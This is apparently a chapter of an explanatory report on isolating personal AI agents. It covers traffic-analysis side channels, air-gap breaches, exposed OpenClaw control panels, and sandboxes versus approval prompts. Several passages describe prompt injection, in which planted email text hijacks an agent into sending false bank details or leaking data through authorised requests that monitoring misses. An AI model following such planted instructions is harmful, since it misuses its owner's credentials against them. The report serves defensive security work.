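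Other attacks work between programs inside one VM. In November, Google Cloud warned customers about three flaws in AMD's Turin server processors that could leak data this way. Customers must update the VM's operating system and then stop and start the VM, according to The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026). *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* (Kovacs, 2026) describes another Spectre attack, on web browsers, language runtimes and the operating system's kernel. A personal agent often uses a browser, which runs code from the pages the agent visits.

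### What encrypted traffic reveals

Encryption hides the content of a message but not its approximate size or when it was sent. Most chatbots stream their answers, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it. Anyone who can record the traffic can therefore see packet sizes and timings that depend on the text. In 2024, Weiss and colleagues used token lengths to reconstruct 27% of responses and infer the topic of 53%, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026).

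*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether an observer could pick out conversations on a chosen topic. The two Microsoft researchers sent 28 models 100 differently worded questions about the legality of money laundering, each repeated 100 times, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers on the packet sizes and timing. Each classifier's score combined the share of target conversations it found with the share of its alarms that were correct, and a perfect score was 100%. The best classifier scored above 98% on 17 models, 82–84% on Google's Gemini models and 71–78% on Amazon's Nova models.

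McDonald and Bar Or also projected what would happen if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the topic. For 17 models, they estimated that an observer could find a fifth of the target conversations without a false alarm. They advise reading these figures conservatively. The experiment had only 11,716 unrelated questions, so even if a classifier made no mistakes on them, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3 in 11,716 at the 95% confidence limit. At that rate, 10,000 conversations would produce about 2.6 false alarms and 0.2 correct ones, so only about 7% of alarms would be correct.

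### What the providers changed

OpenAI and xAI introduced defences in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI's method, which Microsoft copied, adds random text of varying length to each piece of a streamed answer. Cloudflare had made a similar change in 2024. Some of the other providers declined to act, and several never replied.

Random padding lowered the classifier's score for one Microsoft-hosted model only from 97.5% to 92.9%. Microsoft's own announcement, *Whisper Leak* (2025), nevertheless describes the remaining risk as no longer practical. That may be true for an observer searching millions of conversations for a rare topic, because a slightly higher false-alarm rate would produce far more false alarms than correct matches. The claim is less reassuring for someone already under surveillance.

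Other countermeasures had similar limits. Sending tokens in groups of five worked well for most models but lowered the score for GPT-4o mini by only 3.5 percentage points. Injecting fake packets lowered it by 4.8 points and typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found full defences in only one of seven common ways of deploying a chatbot. Their system recovered about 70% of the information in medical and legal conversations, including the users' questions. The attacker needs access to the same application to collect example conversations. The researchers reported that OpenAI padded traffic from its chat website but not from its API, the interface that personal agents normally use. McDonald and Bar Or cite a change to OpenAI's API software as evidence of padding, so which traffic OpenAI padded may have changed while the two groups were working.

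Microsoft also suggests turning off streaming. This has little downside for a personal agent, because nobody is reading its output live while it does background tasks such as sorting mail. An observer would still learn the approximate length of each answer and how long it took.

### Traffic from agents

An agent's traffic can reveal more than a chatbot's because each tool call adds a pause or a burst of data. For *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025), Zhang, Deng and colleagues recorded encrypted traffic between users and online agents. Their classifier distinguished five kinds of activity with 94.1% accuracy and identified which of 50 agents a person was using with 86.7% accuracy. The researchers also tried to infer the occupations of 49 volunteers from the mix of agents each one preferred. The correct occupation, out of 12 broad groups, was among their top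 three guesses 69.1% of the time.

*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) studied the link between agents and their model, which is closer to how an agent runs at home. Small teams of agents worked on ten kinds of task, such as coding, contract analysis and bargaining. A classifier identified the kind of task with about 85% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. With only one agent's traffic, accuracy was 66.5% or 78%, depending on how the team was organised. It was still 54–59% without any information about packet sizes, so padding alone would not conceal the kind of task.

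The observer's job was easier in these tests than it would be in a real household. Every task belonged to one of the ten known kinds, and the researchers assumed that the observer could tell exactly when each task began and ended. All the agents used the same small model on a laboratory server. When the classifier was trained on teams of agents organised in one way and tested on teams organised in another, its accuracy fell from 83% to 52%. A personal agent with its own mix of skills, memory and schedules may differ from the training examples more than those teams differed from each other.

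Running the model at home removes the traffic to a model provider, but the agent's browsing remains visible. Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (*Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, 2025) found that such agents visit 70–140 web domains for a single question. An internet provider could use the domains and timing of these visits to recover over 73% of what the researchers counted as the question's purpose and subject knowledge. Over several sessions, it could infer up to 19 of 32 personal traits. The researchers assumed that the owner used neither a VPN (a service that carries traffic through an encrypted tunnel) nor encryption of domain names. Countermeasures such as decoy searches reduced the attack's success by 29% on average.

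### Who can observe the agent

Where an agent runs determines who can use these channels. The table assumes the agent uses a hosted model and no VPN.

| Observer | Rented cloud VM | VM on the owner's laptop | Dedicated machine at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another customer on the same processor | Possibly the agent's memory, including its tokens | No other customers | No other customers |
| Whoever controls the host | The VM's whole memory, unless it has special protection | The VM's whole memory; normally this is the owner, or malware on the laptop | No separate host |
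| A hijacked agent using a processor side channel | Possibly other customers' data, but nothing on the owner's laptop | Possibly data on the owner's laptop | Only data on the agent's own machine |
| The home network and internet provider | Only the owner's own connections to the VM or chat service | Domains, packet sizes and timing | Domains, packet sizes and timing |
| The cloud company's network | Domains, packet sizes and timing | Nothing directly | Nothing directly |

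In all three arrangements, the model provider receives the prompts directly, so it doesn't need a side channel. A VPN hides the domains the agent contacts from the internet provider but reveals them to the VPN company.

The cloud operator has by far the most access in the table. In ordinary virtualization, the hypervisor can read and change everything in a VM's memory, as *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains. Confidential VMs are meant to prevent this by encrypting memory with keys that the hypervisor never holds. Researchers found several ways around that protection in 2026. *SKYFALL* describes an attack that lets privileged software on the host read data from AMD's confidential VMs. Another attack, Mior, can also change a VM's memory and forge the signed report of which software it runs, according to The Hacker News' *Side-Channel Attack*. Both attacks require control of the hypervisor. Intel's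 *TDXRay* (2026) acknowledges a paper on inferring data from Intel's confidential VMs and recommends that software inside the VM follow Intel's side-channel guidance. A confidential VM still protects its owner better against a curious employee than an ordinary VM does.

When an agent runs in a VM on a laptop, the main risk from processor side channels is that a hijacked agent could read the owner's other data. The hijacker already has the credentials granted to the agent, and reading memory at a few bytes per second is a slow way to look for more. Running the agent on a dedicated machine removes this risk, but the machine's network traffic is as visible as the laptop's.

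### Whether anyone has used these attacks

There appears to be no public report of anyone using a processor side channel or traffic analysis against a personal agent. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reported no indication that attackers had used Whisper Leak. Hertogh and colleagues knew of no earlier realistic attack like theirs on a commercial cloud.

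The lack of reported attacks is only weak evidence that nobody has tried one. Google's and Amazon's monitoring did not detect months of work on L1TF Reloaded, although Google had been watching for certain L1TF attacks since 2018. Someone who only records network traffic leaves no trace on the agent's computer.

The laboratory experiments also skip much of the work a real attacker would have to do. Hertogh and colleagues put both VMs on the same machine themselves, whereas an attacker would have to get a VM onto the machine running a particular person's agent, in a very large fleet. *Detecting Shadow AI* notes that traffic analysis requires a recording point on the network path and a trained classifier for each agent and provider, and yields only probabilities. A thief who wants the agent's mailbox would probably find it easier to send a prompt injection by email. Traffic analysis makes more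 sense for an internet provider or a government, which may already have access to the traffic and can watch one household for months. If the agent does the same job every morning, such an observer gets a new sample each day.

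## Breached air gaps and what they show about separate machines

An air-gapped computer sends no network traffic for an observer to record. Armies and governments use air gaps to protect their most sensitive computers, but attackers have still gotten malicious software (malware) into some of them and data out. In the documented cases, people carried the malware across on USB drives, usually without knowing it.

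### agent.btz and Stuxnet

In 2008 somebody plugged an infected flash drive into a US military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The malware, called agent.btz, spread through the networks of US Central Command, including classified ones that the military kept separate from the internet. William Lynn, then the deputy secretary of defense, gave this account two years later. Antipov (2026), in *Четырнадцать месяцев позора Пентагона после похода за флешками в соседний ларек*, traces the incident to a trip to a nearby kiosk to buy flash drives. The clean-up took about 14 months.

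The Pentagon has not published how long agent.btz was on its networks before analysts noticed it that October. It may well have been there for months, since the antivirus company F-Secure had found the same malware in June. Lynn blamed a foreign intelligence agency without naming it. Some researchers attribute agent.btz to Turla, a group linked to Russia, but others are not convinced, according to a review of the known attacks on air-gapped networks by the Slovak security company ESET (2021).

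Stuxnet targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where it made centrifuges spin at damaging speeds and may have destroyed about a thousand of them. The plant's control computers were not connected to the internet, but the malware could spread on USB drives, and its makers probably relied on contractors to bring it in. A Belarusian antivirus company discovered it in June 2010, but somebody had submitted an older version to a public virus-scanning service in November 2007, so it went unrecognised for at least two and a half years. Most experts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel. American officials have described the operation to journalists anonymously, but neither government has formally acknowledged it.

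Stuxnet carried its instructions with it, so it did its damage without any message from outside. An air gap can make data hard to steal but give little protection against harmful instructions that somebody brings in. This matters for an AI agent because its instructions can be ordinary text in a document.

### What 17 toolkits had in common

ESET counted 17 toolkits built to attack air-gapped networks, four of which became known in the first half of 2020. All of them attacked Windows computers, used USB drives to carry data across the gap, and were designed for some form of spying. Even Stuxnet collected information about the engineering projects on the computers it infected, according to SecurityWeek. Three of the 17 are known only from leaked documents, so ESET's researchers could not examine the malware.

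Most of the toolkits rely on a second computer that is online. The attackers infect it first, often through an email attachment, and the malware waits for somebody to insert a USB drive. When the same drive goes into an isolated computer, the malware runs there and copies files to the drive. It sends the files to the attackers once the drive is back in the online computer. About half of the toolkits could only extract data, while the others could also receive new commands, though most supported only a few. In rarer cases no online computer was involved, and the attackers apparently had someone on site.

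The attackers were all well-resourced groups of the kind that usually work for governments. Several of their toolkits ran for years before anyone exposed them. USBStealer, for example, dates from 2005, but SecurityWeek reports that nobody described it publicly until 2014. Part of the reason is that security companies find new malware through reports that their products send over the internet, and an air-gapped computer sends none. The 17 known toolkits may therefore not be typical of those that nobody has found.

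### Cases since 2021

ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes a spying group's attacks on a South Asian country's embassy in Belarus and a government organisation in an EU country. The group used tools for air-gapped systems at the embassy from at least August 2019, about five years before the public learned of them. It attacked the government organisation several times between May 2022 and March 2024. TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* reports that the attackers again got in through USB drives. It also refers to several European governments, whereas ESET identifies only one besides the embassy.

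Nobody has established who is behind GoldenJackal. SecurityWeek's *Cyberspies Target Air-Gapped Systems at European Government Organization* mentions small overlaps with Turla. These are weak evidence because groups can copy or share tools.

In December 2025, researchers at the security company Zscaler found a campaign they named Ruby Jumper. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) attributes it with high confidence to APT37, a group backed by North Korea, based on several similarities to the group's earlier work, including a spying program it had used before. The malware can spread to isolated Windows computers on removable media, which can then carry commands in and stolen data out. The attackers sent commands to internet-connected computers through commercial cloud storage, where their traffic could look like that of other users.

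Park does not name a victim or report that the malware reached an air-gapped computer. The decoy document was an Arabic translation of a North Korean newspaper article, which suggests that the target was interested in North Korean media. Ruby Jumper is therefore good evidence that a government-backed group is still trying to reach air-gapped computers through USB drives, but not that it has succeeded.

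A Japanese case involved much simpler malware. In September 2026 Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force published its findings on an infected USB drive at a regional headquarters in Itami. 三村 (2026), in *陸自、マルウェア感染USBは隊員の持ち込みと判明 正規調達を経ず機密系システムで使用、入手経路は特定できず*, reports that a member of the force had brought the drive in against the rules. Staff registered it as official equipment during the response to the 2024 Noto earthquake, and from April 2024 they used it on systems that included some cut off from the internet. They skipped the virus check required at every use, and nobody found the malware until February 2025. The member had not known about the infection, according to 埼玉新聞's *感染ＵＳＢ、陸自隊員が持ち込み*, and investigators could not establish where the drive came from.

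Earlier press reports had described something more serious. *USB drives carrying China-linked malware infected Japanese military networks* (Cluley, 2026) summarised an investigation by the newspaper Nikkei, based on leaked documents, into counterfeit drives delivered during the earthquake relief. CyberInsider adds that the incident reportedly affected more than 50 computers, some of them used for classified command and control, and that staff found the malware after noticing one computer running slowly. The defence ministry says the malware only copied itself, did not steal data or contact anyone, and did not spread to the systems the drive was connected to. It has not confirmed a Chinese origin. The accounts may differ partly because 50 is the number of computers on which staff used the drives, but that is a guess.

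This malware had no way to pass information to an attacker, so it doesn't meet ESET's definition of an air-gap attack toolkit. Its presence on those systems is still worrying, because if such crude malware could go unnoticed for ten months on a drive used with isolated military computers, malware from a careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for longer.

The Japanese government responded by preparing a survey of USB drives in local governments nationwide (Nakanishi, 2026, *Japan launches nationwide USB security review after military malware incident*). Mie Prefecture had already examined its own by early July and found malware, all of it old and inactive, on 47 of more than 10,000 drives (林, 2026, *三重県、庁内のUSBメモリ47個からマルウェア検知 陸自の報道受け1万個超を一斉調査*). The final count was 12,357 drives, of which 3,789, or about 31%, were employees' own (岡田, 2026, *三重県庁、私物USBメモリ全廃 全体の3割・3789個が私物だった*). The prefecture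 has since banned personal drives. Fewer than one drive in 200 carried malware, but at that rate an office with thousands of drives will have some infected ones.

In each of the newer cases, removable media carried the malware or were meant to carry it, so none of them changes ESET's main finding.

### Signals by radio, sound and light

Researchers have found many other ways to get data out of an air-gapped computer in the lab. Mordechai Guri of Ben-Gurion University in Israel is the best known of them, and his team has made computers send data through radio waves, sound and light from ordinary parts. These covert channels work only if the attacker's software is already running on the isolated computer and the attacker has a receiver nearby.

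In 2024 Guri published RAMBO, which uses radio signals. It reached 1,000 bits per second at about three metres, and slower transmissions worked at up to seven. In 2025 he published SmartAttack, which uses sound too high for people to hear and a smartwatch as the receiver. It sent up to 50 bits per second over more than six metres. The attacker must infect both the isolated computer and the watch of somebody who comes near it.

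At these speeds an attacker can steal a key much more easily than a photo album. The 300-character token from the previous section is 2,400 bits, which would take 2.4 seconds with RAMBO at its fastest and 48 seconds with SmartAttack. A five-megabyte photo would take 11 hours with RAMBO and more than nine days with SmartAttack.

Researchers continue to find such channels. Ahmed (2026), in *SPECTER Attack Uses USB Power Signals to Leak Data From Air-Gapped PCs*, describes one from October 2026 that leaks data through changes in USB power, for example to a charging phone. It too works only if the attacker has already compromised the computer.

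ESET found no publicly analysed attack that used any channel of this kind, although some people had alleged sightings. The closest thing to real-world use may be a US National Security Agency programme that the New York Times reported in 2014. The agency had reportedly reached offline computers by radio, using tiny transmitters secretly built into the computers or their USB plugs. That required extra hardware, whereas Guri's methods use parts the computer already has.

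Radio and sound channels may be in use undetected, because a radio signal leaves little trace once it has stopped. But the malware that sends the signal has to reach the computer first, and if such channels were common, investigators might have been expected to find one in at least one of the 17 toolkits they discovered. ESET advises organisations to deal with USB drives before methods that nobody has been caught using. A household has even less reason to start with radio shielding.

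### The links a dedicated machine keeps

An agent's dedicated machine is seldom air-gapped. The attackers in these cases had to wait for somebody to carry a drive to the isolated machine, and sometimes to carry it back. An agent that checks its owner's email every ten minutes takes in outside text 144 times a day and can send replies, all without anyone moving a drive.

The table lists the links such a machine usually keeps. The last column describes the case where the owner runs the model on the agent's own machine and changes nothing else.

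| Link | What can come in | What can go out | With a local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The model's replies, including the commands the agent runs | Prompts, with memory files and parts of documents | Removed |
| Messaging accounts | The owner's orders and other people's messages | Replies and attached files | Remains |
| Home network | Connections from other devices, including infected ones | Connections to the router, printers and storage drives | Remains |
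| Synchronized cloud accounts | Files, mail, calendar entries and perhaps saved passwords | Anything the agent changes or deletes there | Remains |
| Shared folders | Files from the owner's laptop | Files that the laptop may later open | Remains |
| Removable media | Files, and any malware on the drive | The same | Remains |

A synchronized folder carries files between machines, as the USB drive did in ESET's cases, but nobody has to plug it in. If the owner saves a malicious document in the folder on the laptop, a copy reaches the agent's machine within seconds or minutes, and a harmful file from a hijacked agent reaches the laptop just as fast. Ruby Jumper also shows that a rule allowing traffic only to well-known cloud services may not stop theft, because the attacker can have an account with the same service.

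The owner uses a chat account every day to communicate with the agent. Anyone who takes over that account can give the agent orders from anywhere, however well its machine is separated from the owner's laptop. The account gives the hijacker a two-way connection, which the more advanced toolkits had to create with hidden files on USB drives. Some owners add another way in by exposing the agent's control panel to the internet.

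The link to a hosted model is unusual because the model's replies determine what the agent does. The provider, or anyone who manages to insert their own replies, can influence the agent without exploiting a flaw in its software. Most owners will reasonably accept this risk, since a large provider has much to lose.

An owner can cut several of these links with little inconvenience. A guest network can keep the agent away from the family's other devices, if the router actually separates them. The agent rarely needs the owner's whole cloud drive or a shared folder that is always open, and it almost never needs a USB drive. Cutting these links protects the laptop and the owner's other computers, but gives much less protection to the mailbox and calendar.

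The operating system matters less for prompt injection than it did for the attacks in ESET's review. None of the 17 toolkits in that review would have worked on a Mac or on Linux, where personal agents often run. More than three quarters of them relied on Windows shortcuts or on the feature that starts programs automatically from a USB drive. A prompt injection is only text, so it works on any system if the model follows it. An owner who copies a folder of downloaded documents to the agent's machine may therefore bring in an attack that a virus scanner would not recognise.

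### What a local model changes

A local model keeps prompts at home and ends the traffic to a provider. It also removes the need for a provider's key on the machine, so nobody can steal that key and run up a bill.

Running the model locally leaves the other five links unchanged. A local model reads the same emails as a hosted one and can be hijacked by the same instructions in them. The agent also still has the password or token for the mail account, so a hijacker can send mail in the owner's name wherever the model runs.

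Running a local model may even leave the owner worse off. The models that fit on an ordinary home computer are generally less capable than the largest hosted ones and may be easier to fool. They are also slower on cheap hardware, which matters when an agent has to read a long document or take 30 steps to finish a task. An owner may have to buy a much more expensive computer to get acceptable results. The provider of a hosted model may also screen requests for signs of abuse, but a local model has no such screening unless the owner adds it.

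A local model mainly protects privacy. It does little on its own to prevent hijacking, but an owner who wants to disconnect the agent completely needs one.

### An agent with no connection at all

If the agent runs on a local model, its owner can unplug the network cable and turn off Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, leaving removable media as the only link in the table. The agent can still search and summarise documents, sort photos, transcribe recordings, keep household accounts and draft letters. It can also keep its memory and run scheduled jobs. It cannot answer a message, notice that a flight is late, look up a price or add an appointment to a shared calendar.

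An air gap is the only form of isolation that also limits the misuse of credentials the agent has been given. A mail token is useless on a computer that can't reach the mail server, and the owner has no reason to put one there. A hijacker would have to steal the token and move it to a computer with a connection. The agent's mistakes also stay on its machine, where the owner can usually undo them from a backup.

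An owner could restore some of the lost usefulness by hand. Once a week they might export new mail to a USB drive, let the agent draft replies, and carry the drafts back to send from the laptop. A person would handle every reply before it went out. But replies could be a week late, and the drive would cross between the machines 104 times a year. The toolkits exploited this routine. A drive used for nothing else is safer than one with other uses, but it still has to go into the online laptop, where malware could infect it. The drafts also warrant some suspicion, because an instruction planted in an email can lead the agent to include a false bank account number or a harmful link.

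Updates have to cross the air gap in the same way, including new versions of the model, which can be many gigabytes. An owner who finds this tedious will probably stop updating, leaving the software's known flaws unfixed. These flaws matter less on a machine that nobody can reach over a network, but they make it easier for malware on a drive to infect the machine.

The earlier formula gives a rough idea of whether an air gap is worth it. A dedicated machine that holds none of the owner's data and can't reach the laptop still has an expected loss of $200 a year through granted credentials. Suppose an air gap reduces the chance of a hijack from 2% to 0.2% and the possible loss from $10,000 to $1,000, mostly in damaged files. The expected loss falls to $2 a year, a saving of $198. But if the connected agent saves its owner one more hour a week than the offline one, and the owner values an hour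 at $20, disconnecting it costs $1,040 a year.

On these assumptions, the air gap is worth its cost only if the credentials granted to the agent could cost the owner more than about $52,000. Most of that potential loss probably comes from one or two accounts, such as a brokerage or a cryptocurrency wallet, and keeping those away from the agent would be far cheaper than taking the agent offline. An offline agent makes more sense for someone who mainly wants to protect the material itself, such as a lawyer with case files or a journalist with a source's documents, and who needs the agent to read it but not to send anything.

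## How personal agents are deployed in practice

Most of the published evidence about installations concerns OpenClaw, and much of it comes from companies that scan the internet for exposed software. These scans detect only installations that are reachable from the internet, so they over-represent careless owners. Users' descriptions of their own set-ups are biased the other way, because people who write about security have usually taken some precautions.

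### Exposed control panels

OpenClaw's gateway serves a web control panel from which the owner can run the agent. Anyone on the internet can find the panel if the owner has left it on a public address.

SecurityScorecard, which rates companies' security, began scanning for OpenClaw in early 2026. Its *How exposed OpenClaw deployments turn agentic AI into an attack surface* reports more than 40,000 exposed installations in the first 24 hours. The count kept rising because so many people were installing the program, whereas such counts usually fall as people fix the problem. A news story that February was headlined *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*.

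Articles about these scans give several other totals, partly because SecurityScorecard's public dashboard updates every 15 minutes (*SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis*, 2026). On 9 February, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported 28,663 internet addresses in 76 countries. HEAL Security's *15,200 OpenClaw Control Panels with Full System Access Exposed to the Internet* gives 42,900 addresses in 82 countries. Some articles count installations instead of addresses. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports 40,214 installations on the same 28,663 addresses, or about 1.4 per address.

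Censys, another scanning company, has published counts over a longer period. The first is in its *OpenClaw in the Wild*, and later ones appear in *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) and *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026). Outsiders can also search Censys's data. CyberDesserts did so in March for *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026), as did an executive at the security company Cato Networks during an interview that Claw Times carries.

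| Date in 2026 | Count from Censys's data | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | 2 | Pogorelec |
| 31 January | 21,639 | Censys |
| Late March | Almost 500,000 | Claw Times |
| 31 March | 63,070 | CyberDesserts |
| 7 April | 85,478 | Pogorelec |
| July | More than 54,000 | Sabin |

The figure of almost 500,000 is about eight times the one from 31 March, although both came from the same company's data within days of each other. CyberDesserts published its query, which looked for OpenClaw on four ports and counted only computers that had responded since 30 March. The Cato executive's search may have matched anything that mentioned the name, but that is a guess. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, repeats the half-million figure without adding evidence for it. The lower figure fits Censys's own earlier and later counts much better.

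CyberDesserts compared its total with SecurityScorecard's 135,000 and concluded that exposure had fallen by about 53% in six weeks. But the two companies used different methods, and the counts from Censys's data nearly tripled between the end of January and the end of March. There is better evidence of a fall between April and July, when Censys's count dropped by about 37%. Owners may have secured their panels or lost interest in OpenClaw.

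The total also depends on how a scanner recognises the program and how long the count runs. Censys's January search looked for page titles containing OpenClaw's earlier names, Clawdbot and Moltbot, so it would have missed a panel that already had the new name. Modat, another security company, started from 1,487 computers that announced the service over the network and found that only 88 had panels the public could reach on 28 January. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, reports more than 30,000 installations over 13 days, but a server that changed its address during that time could have been counted twice.

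A stranger who finds a panel can't necessarily use it. Most of the panels that Censys found in January required a token, and Sabin cautions that the later figures do not establish that attackers could exploit the installations. However, SiliconANGLE reports that SecurityScorecard flagged 12,812 installations as vulnerable to remote code execution, in which an attacker runs commands on the machine from elsewhere. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) cites an investigation by the journalist Brian Krebs that found hundreds of panels leaking complete configuration files, including keys and tokens.

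Zheng and colleagues also describe a flaw in early versions that let an attacker steal the gateway's token if the owner clicked a malicious link. The attacker could then take full control of the agent and run commands on its machine. Version 2026.1.29 fixed the flaw.

### Where the exposed agents run

About half of the installations that CyberDesserts counted were on servers of the Chinese cloud companies Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. Many others were on European and American cloud services. Renting a server keeps the agent away from the files on the owner's laptop, which is most of what a VM or dedicated machine is meant to do. But the owner also needs a way to reach the server. A panel on a public address is easy to use, but OpenClaw's documentation recommends an encrypted tunnel instead.

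*ASTELD* lists badly configured Docker containers among the common reasons that a gateway meant for local use ends up on the internet. Such a container may still keep the agent away from the host's files even though strangers can reach its control panel. Docker may also explain a disagreement about OpenClaw's network settings. Censys found in January that the gateway accepted only local connections by default, whereas SiliconANGLE reported in February that it listened on every network interface.

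CyberDesserts also found web servers on roughly half of these machines and databases on thousands, though outsiders can't tell whether the databases held anything important. One installation in Malaysia ran on a home storage device that also ran remote-desktop and VPN services. Anyone who hijacks an agent on a machine like that may find much more than the agent's own credentials.

These figures are weak evidence about typical households. Home routers normally block incoming connections, so the scans usually miss agents running on a laptop or an old Mac at home. They also miss agents behind private tunnels. The scans count panels without recording whether the agent behind each one runs in a container, in a VM or directly on the host, so they don't measure how many owners choose each kind of isolation.

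### Malware that copies the agent's files

In February 2026 Hudson Rock, a company that studies stolen data, reported an infection in which an infostealer copied a victim's OpenClaw configuration and workspace files. An infostealer is malware that searches a computer for passwords and other valuable data and sends them to a criminal. According to The Hacker News (2026), Hudson Rock's chief technology officer thought this one was probably a variant of Vidar, which has been in use since 2018.

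This malware collected files by extension and folder name, and it took OpenClaw's files even though nobody had designed it to attack AI agents. The stolen files contained the gateway's token, the victim's email address and the cryptographic keys that identify the victim's device. SC Media reports that a thief could use the keys to sign messages as that device, and could use the token to connect to the agent if its port was open to the internet. Hudson Rock's researchers expected criminals to build malware features for reading agents' files, as they had already done for Chrome and Telegram.

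In this case the threat to the agent came from the owner's computer. A dedicated machine would help, because malware on the laptop could not simply copy files from another computer's disk. A VM on the same laptop would help less, because although a basic infostealer might overlook files inside the VM's disk image, an attacker who controls the host can open the image or read the VM's memory.

### OpenClaw's current defaults

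OpenClaw has one setting for where commands run and another for whether it asks before running them. Commands run on the host unless the owner turns on the sandbox. In documentation from September 2026, OpenClaw's developers write that host commands also run without approval prompts by default. They describe this as an intentional choice for a single trusted operator, not a vulnerability.

A new OpenClaw installation lets the agent run any command its user account can run, without asking. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026) reports that version 2.0 added a sandbox for untrusted code but left it off. The update also added a credential store but did not encrypt the credentials on disk, so an infostealer that copied the store could probably read them.

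The same default applies to nodes, the other devices an owner pairs with the gateway. An owner might run the gateway on a dedicated machine and then pair their laptop as a node so the agent can fetch files. Unless the owner restricts which commands the laptop accepts, a hijacked agent may be able to run commands on it without having to escape any isolation.

An experienced administrator can change these settings in minutes. Zheng and colleagues argue that many other users don't know about the risks, can't tell from the documentation what to do about them, or lack the skills to do it. For these users, the defaults largely determine how well the agent is isolated.

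### Why users choose a boundary over prompts

Approval prompts can make such an agent safer, but users may pay less attention to them over time. Anthropic originally relied on these prompts for Claude Code, and users approved about 93% of requests. That doesn't prove they were careless, since most of the requests may have been harmless. But Anthropic's engineers found that the more requests people saw, the less attention they paid to each, and that this problem appeared within weeks of the product's release.

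The engineers then added a sandbox that lets the agent read files but write only inside the project folder, and that blocks network access by default. The agent can work mostly without asking for permission inside the sandbox, and permission requests fell by 84%. This figure doesn't measure how much harm the sandbox prevents, but people are more likely to read the requests when there are fewer of them.

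Experienced users let Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted it more often. They had apparently switched from checking each step to watching for signs of trouble. An owner can't watch a persistent personal agent that works while they are asleep, and if it has to ask for approval overnight, the job stops until someone wakes up.

Some developers turn off permission prompts and rely on an isolation boundary instead. Illuminated Computing's *My Claude Code Setup* (2026) calls working with prompts too tedious and assumes that everyone skips them. But the author refuses to run the agent unrestricted on their own account, which holds cloud and GitHub credentials, login keys for other computers, configuration files from dozens of customers, and a signed-in browser. An agent running on that account could use all of these as ambient credentials.

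Other developers have chosen different boundaries for the same reason. Stapelberg (2026), in *Coding Agent VMs on NixOS with microvm.nix*, runs agents in a microVM that has no access to personal files and can be discarded if malware gets in. Tavares (2026) prefers a simpler setup in which the agent has its own user account on a Mac, with no access to external storage. The agent uses a separate key for each code project, which limits what a thief could do with any one key. However, the account shares the Mac's kernel, so it is a weaker barrier than Stapelberg's microVM.

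These are coding agents, and their owners are programmers. A programmer can often give an agent a copy of a project and discard the copy if something goes wrong. An agent that has to answer email can't work on a disposable copy of the mailbox.

### What a VM hides from security software

Isolation also makes an agent harder to monitor, as companies found with Claude Cowork. Many use endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which watches the programs and files on a computer for signs of an attack. Cowork's entire VM appears to this software as one hypervisor process, whose contents it cannot inspect.

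Anthropic responded by letting administrators retrieve logs of the agent's activity. Its engineers acknowledge that this is not the same as live monitoring, since administrators read the logs after the event. Households have a similar problem, because antivirus software on a laptop won't normally detect a malicious program running inside a VM.

An owner could install security software in the VM as well, but a hijacker with administrator rights there could turn it off. Logs kept outside the VM, such as a record of the addresses the agent contacts, are harder to tamper with.

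Better monitoring would still miss some misuse of the credentials an agent has been granted. Anthropic's engineers point out that when a malicious document causes an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. To detect the misuse, the owner has to know whether they wanted that request, which is much harder than recognising known malware.

### One developer's set-up

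*My Paranoid Coding Machine Setup* (Brendan Long, 9 November 2026) gives an unusually complete account of an isolated agent. Long runs Claude Code with all permission prompts disabled. He worries less about the model doing deliberate harm than about a mistyped command that deletes everything, or malware hidden in software that the agent installs. He most fears that an attacker will use a kernel flaw to reach his own account, record his typing and steal the contents of his password manager.

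One user moved all his agents into a KVM virtual machine on his workstation. The QEMU process that runs the VM has few privileges on the host, and AppArmor restricts it further. Inside the VM, the agents use an ordinary account without root rights, and he keeps a separate administrator account that they can't reach. The agents start containers with Podman, which works without root, instead of Docker, because anyone who can use Docker can easily become root.

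These layers make some known attacks harder. For example, someone who hijacked one of Long's agents would have to gain root inside the VM before they could use a flaw like Januscape. Long also uses a service that applies kernel updates without a restart.

His agents need a graphics card for machine-learning work, which complicated the design. Giving the card to the VM would have left the workstation unusable for him, so he put a separate gVisor container on the host, and the agents send it jobs over an encrypted connection. gVisor passes only approved kinds of request to the card's driver, so an attacker can reach less of the driver's code, but some risk remains. The container also holds an online storage key that works for only one storage area.

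The set-up took more work to build and maintain than most households would put into an agent for tasks like booking restaurants. The VM kept crashing until Long changed how it presented the processor to the software inside, and he rearranged the graphics container because of a fault in gVisor.

Long says he is not trying to protect the agents' own API keys. Claude needs them to do its work, so they stay in the VM, including the keys for GitHub and OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many AI models. He has restricted the keys' permissions as far as he can, and has capped each key's spending on API credits because "Claude doesn’t understand the value of money".

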